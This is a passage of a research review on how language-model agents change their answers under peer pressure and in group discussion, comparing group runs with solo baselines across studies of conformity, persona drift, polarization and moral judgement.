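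Most influence scores between the largest models of the four families were above 0.5. Average scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10), so the listener's identity predicted the outcome better than the speaker's. Both figures mix differences between models with differences between tasks, and four models are a small sample, but each listener's scores also clustered tightly whichever model was speaking.

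Across models and tasks, listeners that were more consistent when alone tended to be more susceptible to influence (rank correlation 0.61). For example, Gemma 27B alone gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet its average influence score as a listener on that task was 0.89.

Backfiring, a form of hardening in which a model gives its own answer more often after peers disagree, occurred in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7% on sentiment. It is only possible where the model's answers varied when it was alone, since an answer it always gives can't become more frequent. Qwen 72B backfired most strongly.

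Much of Qwen's apparent firmness depended on having its own first answer in the prompt. In the sarcasm task, Llama 70B's influence on Qwen was 0.13 with that answer and 0.76 without it. Qwen's influence on Llama was 0.53 either way. Ni and Zou had found the same dependence in a much smaller Qwen model.

Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, so that each model read its own as the peer's. Both models gave more weight to the ones GPT-OSS had written, so the content of the explanation mattered more than which model it was attributed to.

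Some evidence suggests that a model's susceptibility to pressure is stable, at least across similar tasks. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, four wrong peers overturned between 1.8% and 83.7% of a model's correct MMLU answers, depending on the model. Models ranked almost the same on GPQA as on MMLU (correlation 0.97), but less similarly on SimpleQA (0.74). More accurate models yielded less on MMLU and GPQA, while size made no measurable difference. *Jagged Judges* (2026) similarly reports that a model's pattern of yielding to different kinds of pressure was mostly similar across six datasets. The correlation between datasets was typically 0.97 for Grok 4.1 but only 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

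This gives some support to the model reading of profiles, because how easily peers sway a model seems to depend partly on the model itself. This doesn't mean the model's answers are stable.

### When yielding is a mistake and when it is a correction

A model that never changes its answer to a factual question will ignore its peers even when they are right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are unanimously right.

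| | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

Models rely more on their peers when they are less able to check the answer themselves, which is fairly sensible. Most models can't work out the answer to a SimpleQA question if they don't recall it.

Instructions meant to make models firmer mostly made them more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to correct ones. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would therefore reduce errors only if cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong were about twice as common as the reverse. Hussain and Nielbo's own instruction, to change answers only for a reason the model could name, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

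The exception was having the model work through the question first, which raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It changed neither rate measurably on the 37 subjects that depend on recall. The researchers drew this division after seeing the overall pattern, so it needs a test on new questions. The difference makes sense, though, because a derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers.

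It is less clear whether models are easier to mislead than to correct. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which wrong peers increased harmful changes more than correct peers increased helpful ones. In Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU results, by contrast, models accepted a correction in 59.6% of cases and a wrong answer in 22.8%. Both results can hold, because the first compares increases over a baseline and the second compares raw rates.

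### Questions with no answer key

On contested questions, researchers can study how far a model's stance moves and what moves it, but they can't classify the change as an error or a correction. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale. For most of the models, they recorded the probability of each point on the scale, which reveals softening that a yes/no answer would hide.

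Wang and Koch first showed each model an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. When that position was at most two points away, the models' average answer moved 30–50% of the distance towards it. When it was four or more points away, the average answer moved only 7–24% of the distance. Wang and Koch read this as resistance to distant views, but a distant argument may shift a stance about as much as a near one, since half of a two-point gap and a quarter of a four-point gap are both one point. Distance had no such clear effect on a small set of factual questions, where Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all.

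In a second experiment, GPT-4o adopted a position 91% of the time when told it was its own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. The effect was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed earlier answer only 12% of the time when the prompt presented it as a memory. An assigned starting answer, such as the one Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used, may therefore anchor current models much less than it anchored models from 2024.

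Wang and Koch had three peers argue for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 steadily lost confidence in their first answer as more peers opposed it. The five more capable models became more confident even when two of the three peers opposed them. When all three did, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini still gained it. After unanimous opposition, the probability that the more capable models gave to their first answer fell below one half in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the other two models. Every condition included peers, so some of the gain in confidence may have come from answering again.

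An agent's instructions also affect how readily it changes its beliefs. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a written belief about a case in professional ethics, with a stated strength from 1 to 5. The agents changed that belief more often when they were instructed to be more open-minded. Such a change is evidence about a persona, and perhaps very little about the model's default profile.

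In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), three agents scored the reasoning, respectfulness and emotional appeal of 30 political statements from −2 to +2. If their scores differed enough, they saw each other's scores and scored again. The agents moved towards their peers by 0.22 points on average when all three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.41 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.64 on GPT-5.2.

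Hiding the peers' model names in the second round changed these figures by less than 0.02. Effects of identity appeared only when Dietrich also hid the name of the model that supplied the background facts, and the direction of these effects depended on whether the group was mixed. The agents would probably have moved somewhat towards their peers even without seeing the peers' scores. The second round took place only when the first scores differed by more than a small set amount, and scores that differ partly by chance tend to come closer when agents score again.

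### What scripted dissent leaves out

Scripted peers can't change their answers. In a free discussion, the agent under test might persuade some of its peers and break their unanimity before it yields. It would also restate its position in every round, which could make it less likely to switch, while most of these experiments allow a single reply. Many of the prompts, however, encourage switching by asking the model to take its peers' answers into account. A switch could then be compliance with the instruction, and it doesn't show whether the model would give the new answer in private.

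The design also fixes how often peers disagree. It estimates the chance of a switch given dissent, but the amount of change in a real group also depends on how often dissent arises:

share of answers changed = share that meet dissent × chance of switching after dissent

Gemma 27B, an extreme case, labelled about 98% of the sarcasm texts the same way every time, so copies of it could disagree on only about 2%. Even if every disagreement led to a switch, a group of copies would change at most about 2% of its answers on that task. The same model has many more opportunities to switch in a mixed population, where the combined effect of the switches depends on which agents see each other's answers.

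## Policy discussions compared with the same agents working alone

If 25 agents discuss immigration for ten rounds and end up closer together than they began, comparing their stances before and after can't establish that they persuaded one another. Agents also change some answers when asked again, slip out of their personas, and drift as they reread and rewrite their own text, all of which can happen when an agent works alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), for example, compares each agent's first position with its position at its last turn. This measures how much positions change during a debate, which may be more or less than the change the other debaters caused.

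In a solo run, the same agents start from the same positions but see only their own earlier text. Any change in the solo run happened without peers, so researchers can attribute to peers only the difference between the solo run and the group run.

### Measuring the loss beyond solo

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, turned this idea into a measure of homogenization. They score every stance from −1 to +1 and calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance between the agents' stances and the group's mean. Then:

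loss beyond solo = final variance of the solo run − final variance of the group run

A positive value means that the group ended less varied than the same agents did alone. Here is an example with four agents.

| | Start | After working alone | After a group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stances | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.625 | 0.422 | 0.047 |
| Average distance from neutral | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

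Variance fell by 0.375 more in the group than when the agents worked alone (0.422 − 0.047). A before-and-after comparison would overstate the peers' effect as 0.578, the group's whole fall in variance, although about a third of that fall also occurred without them.

The same comparison would understate how much peers hardened the agents' stances. Stances moved 0.125 further from neutral in the group but 0.125 towards neutral when the agents worked alone, so the difference associated with having peers is 0.25.

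### Twenty-five agents on contested topics

Fadel and colleagues used this measure on groups of 25 agents discussing abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether politics should move left. All the agents in a group ran on the same small open-weight model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). Each had a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and an assigned starting stance, with twelve agents on each side and one neutral. Thirteen agents were also told to believe information more readily if it supported their view.

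From the second round on, each agent read its own and its neighbours' last statements, then wrote two or three sentences. Its neighbours were either all 24 other agents or, in two sparser networks, about six of them. A separate model scored each text without being told who had written it.

Groups ended less varied than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 runs. But the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. The average variance fell from 0.573 to 0.324 alone and to 0.113 in groups, so slightly more than half of the drop seen in groups also happened without peers.

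Nearly all of the loss in the solo runs came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance, so the absence of that instruction from later prompts may account for part of the loss. But the solo and group runs both had this change, so it doesn't explain why the groups lost more.

The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups, but fell to 0.60 when agents worked alone. In 53 group runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those runs all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. If agents had averaged their neighbours' views, as in some classical opinion models, these evenly balanced groups would have ended near neutral.

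The outcome for any particular group was hard to predict. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, distributing stances differently among the agents each time. Only 8 of the 36 combinations produced the same kind of outcome, such as full consensus or a surviving split, in all three runs. The peer effect was more consistent, since the loss beyond solo had the same sign in all three runs for 28 combinations.

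The scoring model may exaggerate how extreme the stances were. It gave the same label as a human reader for 62% of texts and came within one step on the seven-point scale for 92%. When the two differed, the model's label was usually more extreme. This probably doesn't explain the extra loss of variance, because the stances that agents declared for themselves also lost more variance than when the agents worked alone in 98 of the 108 runs.

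Fadel and colleagues then tested three ways of prompting agents to keep their differences. In one, each agent gave both a private and a public reply and was told to rely on its own view. In another, each agent first wrote an observation from the standpoint of its role.

The most elaborate method removed names from the arguments, merged near-duplicates and brought back arguments for a side that had almost vanished. Each agent answered twice, with the order of the two sides reversed the second time, and the method changed the agent's stance only if both answers moved in the same direction. Agents whose stance had not changed for two rounds had to respond to a devil's advocate.

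All three methods preserved some variance, but they mostly delayed its loss. Groups typically lost half their variance by round three without these methods, and about one round later with them. By round ten, variance had halved in at least 84 of the 108 runs with each method, compared with 105 without any.

The elaborate method preserved disagreement best, with a final variance of 0.226, roughly midway between the untreated groups and the solo agents. However, it also weakened the strong views the agents started with. In groups that would otherwise have reached consensus, the median distance from neutral fell from 1.00 to 0.54.

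### Six agents and a sealed monologue

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect of peers. The researchers, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off. Each agent played a Korean citizen with a detailed profile and privately chose between two policies. The agents then debated for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side. Every agent read the full transcript before speaking. After each round, the agents chose again without seeing each other's choices.

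The solo version, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, was identical except that each agent saw only its own turns. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Sol. Every group started with three agents in favour of the first policy.

| Choice of policy | In favour of the first after debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary effort | 2.50 | 1.95 |
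| Climate adaptation before clean energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Solar and wind before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans before housing reserved for young families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Across the six models, 41–50% of agents changed sides in the debates and 39–44% did so in the monologues. For five models, the debates and monologues also ended with nearly the same average number of agents on each side. For the sixth, Qwen 3.8 Flash, the difference may have exceeded half an agent per group.

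Two other models rated the agents' monologues at least as highly as their debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Someone who read only the debates could easily have missed this, because the agents answered one another's points, gave more reasons as they went on, and often changed their minds.

Random variation between answers doesn't explain why the groups ended up lopsided. When Jang and colleagues repeated the private question without letting the agents speak, 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers changed, and the rate ranged from 5% to 30% across the six models. But these changes roughly cancelled out, and the groups stayed close to an even split. The agents moved in a common direction only after they had put their views into words, even when no other agent read them. This partly resembles Brauer and colleagues' proposal that people harden their attitudes by repeating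 them, but many of these agents switched sides.

Peers did have some influence on individual groups. The difference between a debate and a monologue was larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue, by an average of 0.32 agents per group for GPT-6 Sol and 0.2 to 0.6 across the models. For GPT-6 Sol, most of this excess came from the question about penalties, where it was 1.2 agents. That was also the only question on which the personas were fairly evenly divided in the initial survey.

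### How restating a position holds it in place

The agents changed position far less when Jang and colleagues reminded them which side they had chosen in the survey. The reminder was one line added to the first speaking prompt, telling the agent that it supported that side. The researchers then asked the private question both with the agent's own turns visible in the transcript and with them removed. The table shows the share of agents that changed sides over three rounds.

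| Model | No reminder | One-line reminder | One-line reminder, own turns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

An agent's own text seems to anchor its position. Once an agent has argued for a side, it reports that side for as long as it can see its argument. In most of these models, removing the argument brought back much of the movement. In a separate test with GPT-6 Sol, removing the turns of a peer on the same side had no such effect.

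An agent could also be treating the reminder as an order about which side to take. This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar effect appeared without any instruction. Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its label. Between 81% and 93% of agents, depending on the model, switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous turn. For GPT-6 Sol, the rate was 93% with that label, 75% with no label, 34% when the argument was labelled as an expert's and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's.

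Anchoring therefore remains strong in some current models, although Wang and Koch found that GPT-5.4 rarely adopted a position presented as its own memory. Jang and colleagues gave their agents personas and only two possible answers, which may have made the supposed earlier turn more influential. The low rate for other participants doesn't contradict the high conformity in Asch-style experiments, where several peers usually agree and the question is often factual.

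Fadel and colleagues' agents changed their views a great deal, even though every prompt stated their initial belief. The researchers described that belief in the past tense and told the agents they could change it. They also showed each agent only the latest of its own statements, so an agent that had shifted slightly would then be anchored to its new view. That could explain why agents working alone hardly changed their views after the second round, while agents with peers continued to change theirs.

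### Why the two studies attribute different amounts to peers

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose two groups of six agents would each split 3–3 if their members worked alone, but discussion moves one to 6–0 and the other to 0–6. The average number of agents on the first side is three in both cases, so an average over groups would show no effect of peers, even though the variance within each group would fall from its maximum to zero.

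Jang and colleagues compared individual groups, which would have revealed swings that large, and found mostly small ones. The amount of disagreement left after agents had worked alone is probably a more important reason. On most of the Korean questions, the monologues already ended with nearly all agents on the same side, so peers could change little. Shao's reasoning-mode groups also had little room to change, since most were already unanimous with the messages hidden. By contrast, Fadel and colleagues' solo agents kept more than half of their variance.

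The personas help explain why the solo runs ended so differently. Fadel and colleagues wrote a stance into each persona and repeated it throughout. Jang and colleagues usually left the agent's position unstated and relied on a profile that often didn't support it. They also had agents choose between two policies, which couldn't show whether an agent had become more firmly committed to its side, as a seven-point scale could.

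Group size, discussion length and the choice of models may also matter. Fadel and colleagues used small models from 2024, ran ten rounds, and let agents read up to 24 peers. Jang and colleagues used mostly newer models, three rounds and five peers. Neither model age nor the number of peers seems enough to explain the difference on its own. GPT-4.1 mini behaved much like the newer models, and groups with about six neighbours per agent still lost more variance than solo agents. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

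### Agreement, compromise and standing still

Studies without a solo run report an even wider range of outcomes. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) found that populations of agents tended to move towards agreeing with whatever statement they were discussing. The agents accepted a peer's opinion more readily when it was more favourable to the statement as worded, a tendency known as agreement drift. This could lead a group to endorse a claim under one wording and reject it under the opposite wording, in which case its answers would reflect the wording rather than a view.

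Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, showed that this drift depends heavily on the model. They had 100 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. In the balanced version, half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. An agent that accepted a neighbour's argument moved one step towards the neighbour's opinion, and one that rejected it moved one step away.

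Llama 3.2 3B agents drifted towards agreement when the two camps had frequent contact. This happened even when only 10 of the 100 agents had agreed at the start, if every contact was between camps. Gemma 3 4B agents stayed evenly split through 100 rounds, however the researchers arranged the contacts.

Gemma's groups also began to shift their opinions when Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinion was distributed among its neighbours, often towards the side with more local support. Gemma's apparent firmness therefore depended on what information it received, as Qwen's did in the experiments with scripted peers.

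A high convergence score can also be weak evidence that agents take the same stance. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports an average score of 0.88 after three rounds of debate between agents on Llama 3.2 3B. The score measures how similar in meaning their final positions were, but two texts about the same policy can resemble each other closely while supporting opposite sides. Without a solo run, it is also unclear how much of the similarity was due to the debate.

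Groups of agents can also fail to polarize where people would. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) based one simulation on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment, in which people had polarized. Four agents began at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and talked until they agreed. Their ratings moved by −0.09 on average, and in 21 of 24 runs their final mean was between 1 and 2. When told to say what they really thought, the agents talked roughly two and a half times as much, but their final ratings were much the same.

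This is nearly the opposite of Fadel and colleagues' result, in which evenly balanced groups moved to extreme positions. The instruction to reach agreement may have encouraged compromise, but Moscovici and Zavalloni's participants also had to agree, so it can't be why the agents differed from people.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of agents from the same American party rarely hardened each other's attitudes. Echo chambers formed on some topics when the researchers added an agent with no stated party. Republicans then hardened on illegal immigration, and Democrats on gun violence and abortion. In the Republican pairs, one agent had often abandoned its persona and taken a contrary position, so the extra agent may have hardened Republican attitudes partly by keeping those agents in character.

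### Comparisons with people

Discussion may change agents' views differently from how it would change people's. Jang and colleagues checked this against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 agents on survey records of real respondents and gave the agents summaries of both sides' arguments before they talked.

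Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After discussion, a majority of agents favoured halting construction under all six models. When the agents worked alone in sealed monologues, their final results were within nine percentage points of those from the debates. Every model correctly identified the real result when asked directly, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the agents' different outcome.

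The real session offered much more than three rounds of text, including expert presentations and time for questions. The nearly flat percentages also don't show that the share of undecided citizens fell from 36% before the process to 3% at the end.

Shao's comparison with human groups suggests a difference between questions that have a right answer and questions that don't. On the logic puzzle, Shao reminded agents of their starting belief at every turn, but only 35% of final answers in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode still matched it. Telling agents to stay in role reduced unanimity in chat mode from 99% to 82%, and adding the reminders did not reduce it further.

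Shao also simulated five classroom groups in Japan that had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents stuck to their assigned opinions more than the students stuck to their own. Five groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the strong effect of reminders on the Korean policy questions. Neither topic had a correct answer that could draw agents away from their starting beliefs.

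Simulated groups may still predict which way an experiment will come out. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to replay group experiments on foreign policy. In one task, groups took more risks in an epidemic when the options described lives lost instead of lives saved. The effects went in the same direction for human and simulated groups in five of six comparisons. But on two of the three tasks, the simulated members' final views varied less than people's.

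### Drift from a persona to the model's default

When agents are given personas, some often shift their views more than others. Bandaru and colleagues had agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party debate for ten rounds. With several models, the Republican usually moved towards the other two, who stayed roughly where they were. They also summarize 2024 work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which agents on three older models converged on a left-leaning stance whatever party they started with.

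If the agents were only persuading one another, the Democrats should also have moved right. A one-sided shift suggests that the underlying model is pulling its agents towards the views it tends to express. Jang and colleagues' monologues support this explanation, because their agents shifted in similar ways without hearing from anyone. On six of seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's debates also ended at nearly the same position whether the agents had started all on one side, all on the other or evenly divided. In these cases, the agents drift from their personas towards a fairly stable position. This supports the model reading of profiles, on which other speakers only mask a profile that comes from training.

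It is less clear that the agents are returning to the model's own default profile. GPT-6 Sol preferred climate adaptation to clean energy in 97% of cases with a full persona but in only 1% with no persona, and its debates ended with almost all six agents in favour of adaptation. It supported solar and wind technology in 12% of cases with a full persona and 100% with no persona, and after debate an average of 1.5 of the six agents supported it. On both questions, the agents drifted towards the answer that GPT-6 Sol usually gave with a full persona, which was the reverse of its answer with no persona. Telling the model only that it was a Korean citizen did not reverse its no-persona answer on either question. On four of the other five questions, its answers with a full persona and with no persona were on the same side.

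An agent can also fail to adopt its assigned persona, rather than adopt it and then drift. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), groups of agents drafted constitutions, with one agent assigned to act as an adversary. In two of the six model families, that agent agreed with the others from the start. A researcher who took the assigned persona as the starting point would have wrongly recorded a conversion. Scoring the agent's first statement, as Fadel and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

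*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. That default may be less stable in other kinds of conversation, such as a long exchange about whether the model has feelings, than in three rounds on housing policy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that Gemma, Qwen and Llama models all moved away from their usual assistant character in long conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI.

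## Moral judgements and conduct alone and in teams

When an agent with a persona changes its view, it may only be dropping its role. To avoid this problem, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave each agent a name but no other character. They used moral dilemmas to test whether models become more utilitarian in groups, meaning more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater overall benefit. Earlier experiments had found this shift in human groups.

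### A shift towards accepting harm

Keshmirian and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each rated the act privately.

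Models rated the acts as more acceptable in groups than alone, but only in "personal" dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. When the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch, the ratings did not change significantly. In personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 1.8 (e^β, with β = 0.594). If a lone model had a 30% chance of rating an act 5 or higher, it would have a 44% chance in a group.

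A second set of more realistic dilemmas gave a much larger coefficient of 2.12, which would raise the same 30% to 78%. This coefficient pools cases of killing one person to save many with cases of non-lethal harm, so it isn't a measure of willingness to kill. The published standard error (0.29) and z-score (9.23) don't match, since 2.12 / 0.29 is 7.3, but the effect is clearly different from zero with either z-score.

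All six models shifted on the personal dilemmas, with coefficients from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. In groups, five models became more accepting of general statements that harm is justified for a greater good. Qwen3 did not, although it had the second-largest shift on the personal dilemmas, so a group can change how a model judges cases without changing the principles it endorses.

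It is unclear why the shift happens. One recent study attributed the shift in people to greater sensitivity to consequences. But Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some acts with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian would endorse. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial between people, but their estimates for impartiality fell in five of the six models.

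The agreement drift that Cau and Pansanella found could produce a similar result, because the agents were rating how acceptable an act was and may have drifted towards approval. The lack of a shift in impersonal dilemmas suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation. In one published discussion, two agents consider a parent forced by an enemy to choose which of two children will die. Their ratings go 2, 3, 4, 5 over the first two rounds and reach 6 by the end, as each agent praises the other's points and adds another reason for sympathy. One of them then gives a private rating of 7. The lone models answered only once, so some of this movement might also have occurred if a model had answered repeatedly on its own.

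### Groups that give more pronounced answers

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) told models that they were part of a group even when they answered alone, which made the solo and group conditions more alike. They used 90 statements that measure two parts of utilitarianism: acceptance of instrumental harm (harming some people for a greater good) and impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone, even at a cost to oneself). Six mostly small models from 2024 and 2025 rated each statement 12 times alone. The models then answered in groups of six, speaking in turn for four rounds, and the researchers averaged the answers from the last round.

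For most models, the group scores differed from the solo scores. The average of the six models' solo scores also predicted a mixed group's scores poorly. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, as if agents were encouraging each other. Erisken and colleagues conclude that solo behaviour doesn't directly predict group behaviour. This may be too pessimistic, because group scores would still be predictable if groups exaggerated solo scores in a regular way. For example, if groups turned a solo 5.5 into 6.3 and a solo 2.5 into 1.7, a simple correction to the solo score would give the group score. The researchers tested whether the two sets of scores were the same, which doesn't rule out such a correction.

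The two studies may even have opposite results on instrumental harm. Lone models in *MAEBE* tended to reject it, so groups that exaggerated this tendency would reject it more firmly, whereas most of Keshmirian and colleagues' groups became more accepting of it. The studies used closely related statements but different models and prompts.

The wording of the statements affected models' answers both alone and in groups, so discussion evidently didn't remove its effect. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statement and the answer scale, so that the same view should have earned the same score. But most models' scores for instrumental harm shifted a lot, sometimes across the neutral point. The researchers suspect that models react most strongly to whichever harm the text mentions first. These shifts fit the view that the models' profiles are artefacts.

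### Answering at once and answering in turn

The order in which agents speak can make the same model look stubborn or compliant. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Each model in a pair gave one of five verdicts, such as "not at fault" or "everyone is at fault", and pairs that disagreed debated for up to four rounds.

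In the first version, both models answered at the same time and saw each other's verdict only before the next round. The published rates of change are out of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those where the models agreed immediately and had no reason to change. The last column of the table shows the rates out of only the dilemmas where the models initially disagreed.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed verdict, of all dilemmas | Changed verdict, of disagreements |
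|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% | GPT 9%, Claude 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini first disagreed and then agreed on 29.0% of the dilemmas. GPT changed its verdict on only six of the 1,000, so nearly all of those agreements must have been on GPT's verdict. GPT cleared the person who wrote the post in 79–85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51–56% for the other models. A pair that includes a model that rarely changes its verdict will therefore tend to judge as that model does.

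In the second version, the models answered in turn. When GPT answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, up from 66% when they answered simultaneously. When Claude answered after GPT, they agreed only 40% of the time, so reading GPT's verdict may have made Claude less likely to give the same one.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies with a statistical model in which the score of each possible verdict is a sum:

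score = model's general preference + pull of the dilemma + inertia (if it was the model's last verdict) + conformity × number of other agents who gave it

The statistical model has separate conformity terms for verdicts from earlier rounds and from the current round. For GPT, having already given a verdict multiplied the odds of giving it again by 8.3, and hearing it from another agent earlier in the same round multiplied them by 9.2. The figures were 4.4 and 1.0 for Claude, and 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini, so GPT had both the strongest inertia and the strongest conformity. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT always gave its first verdict before seeing another, and then tended to repeat it. When it spoke second, it had no earlier verdict of its own to repeat. In Ni and Zou's experiment, how firmly Qwen3.5-4B held to its answer depended on its visible first answer in much the same way.

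DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT but did not conform to earlier speakers, so the two tendencies don't always occur together. When the prompt gave agreement the same priority as correctness, all three main models changed their verdicts more often. The increase was largest for GPT, but it still changed its verdicts much less often than the other two. This supports treating a profile as a property of the model, provided that the profile describes how the model responds to each debate arrangement and not just a single rate of yielding. The three main models are now old, and each debate ran only once.

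In groups of three models, speaking order could affect the verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude third, the groups cleared the writer in over 70% of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

When models changed their verdicts, they usually changed the reasons they gave too. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60% in debates that started with a disagreement and ended in consensus, but by only 6–17% in debates that never reached consensus. A model that switches its verdict also has to write a new justification, so the greater overlap doesn't show that the reasons persuaded either model.

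### Behaviours that need company

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) reports a larger contrast between solo and group conduct. Seven different models discussed a fictional project, usually a food delivery app. Their prompt gave each agent only its own name and the names of the others. Two further models checked every message for five behaviours. At least one of the five appeared in 64.3% of messages in groups, but in 4.2% when the same models worked alone. El Kandoussi concludes that the models' behavioural profiles emerge from interaction and are not existing defaults.

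A lone agent couldn't have shown most of these behaviours. By definition, it cannot assign a task to another named agent or agree with one. It also has no conversation to comment on and nothing to acknowledge with a brief reply such as "Got it". We can therefore infer little about character from the fact that all four behaviours fell to exactly zero in isolation.

An agent can show the fifth behaviour, naming at least two specific technologies, without other agents present. It still fell from 39% of messages in groups to 4% in isolation, and that difference needs explaining. But agents in a group can copy tools from each other's lists, and naming software is a rather weak measure of character.

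El Kandoussi's comparison of mixed groups with groups of identical models is more informative. He measured how similar agents were in their rates of the five behaviours, with 1 meaning that two agents showed the behaviours in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. All the agents were in groups in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the models, although he tested copies of only one model.

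The setting still determined how visible that difference was. Replacing neutral names such as "Agent-A" with the models' real names raised the similarity in mixed groups to 0.77, and removing the prompt raised it to 0.89. An evaluator who saw only the groups without a prompt could have concluded that the seven models had nearly the same character.

In *Can AI agents make law?*, the draft constitutions differed by model family. Z-AI devoted 50% of its clauses to the cognitive autonomy and expression of AI agents, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS. Each session used a single family to play every character, and these figures come from the final drafts, so a family's emphasis can persist through a debate among its own copies. Whether it would persist in a debate with other families is unknown.

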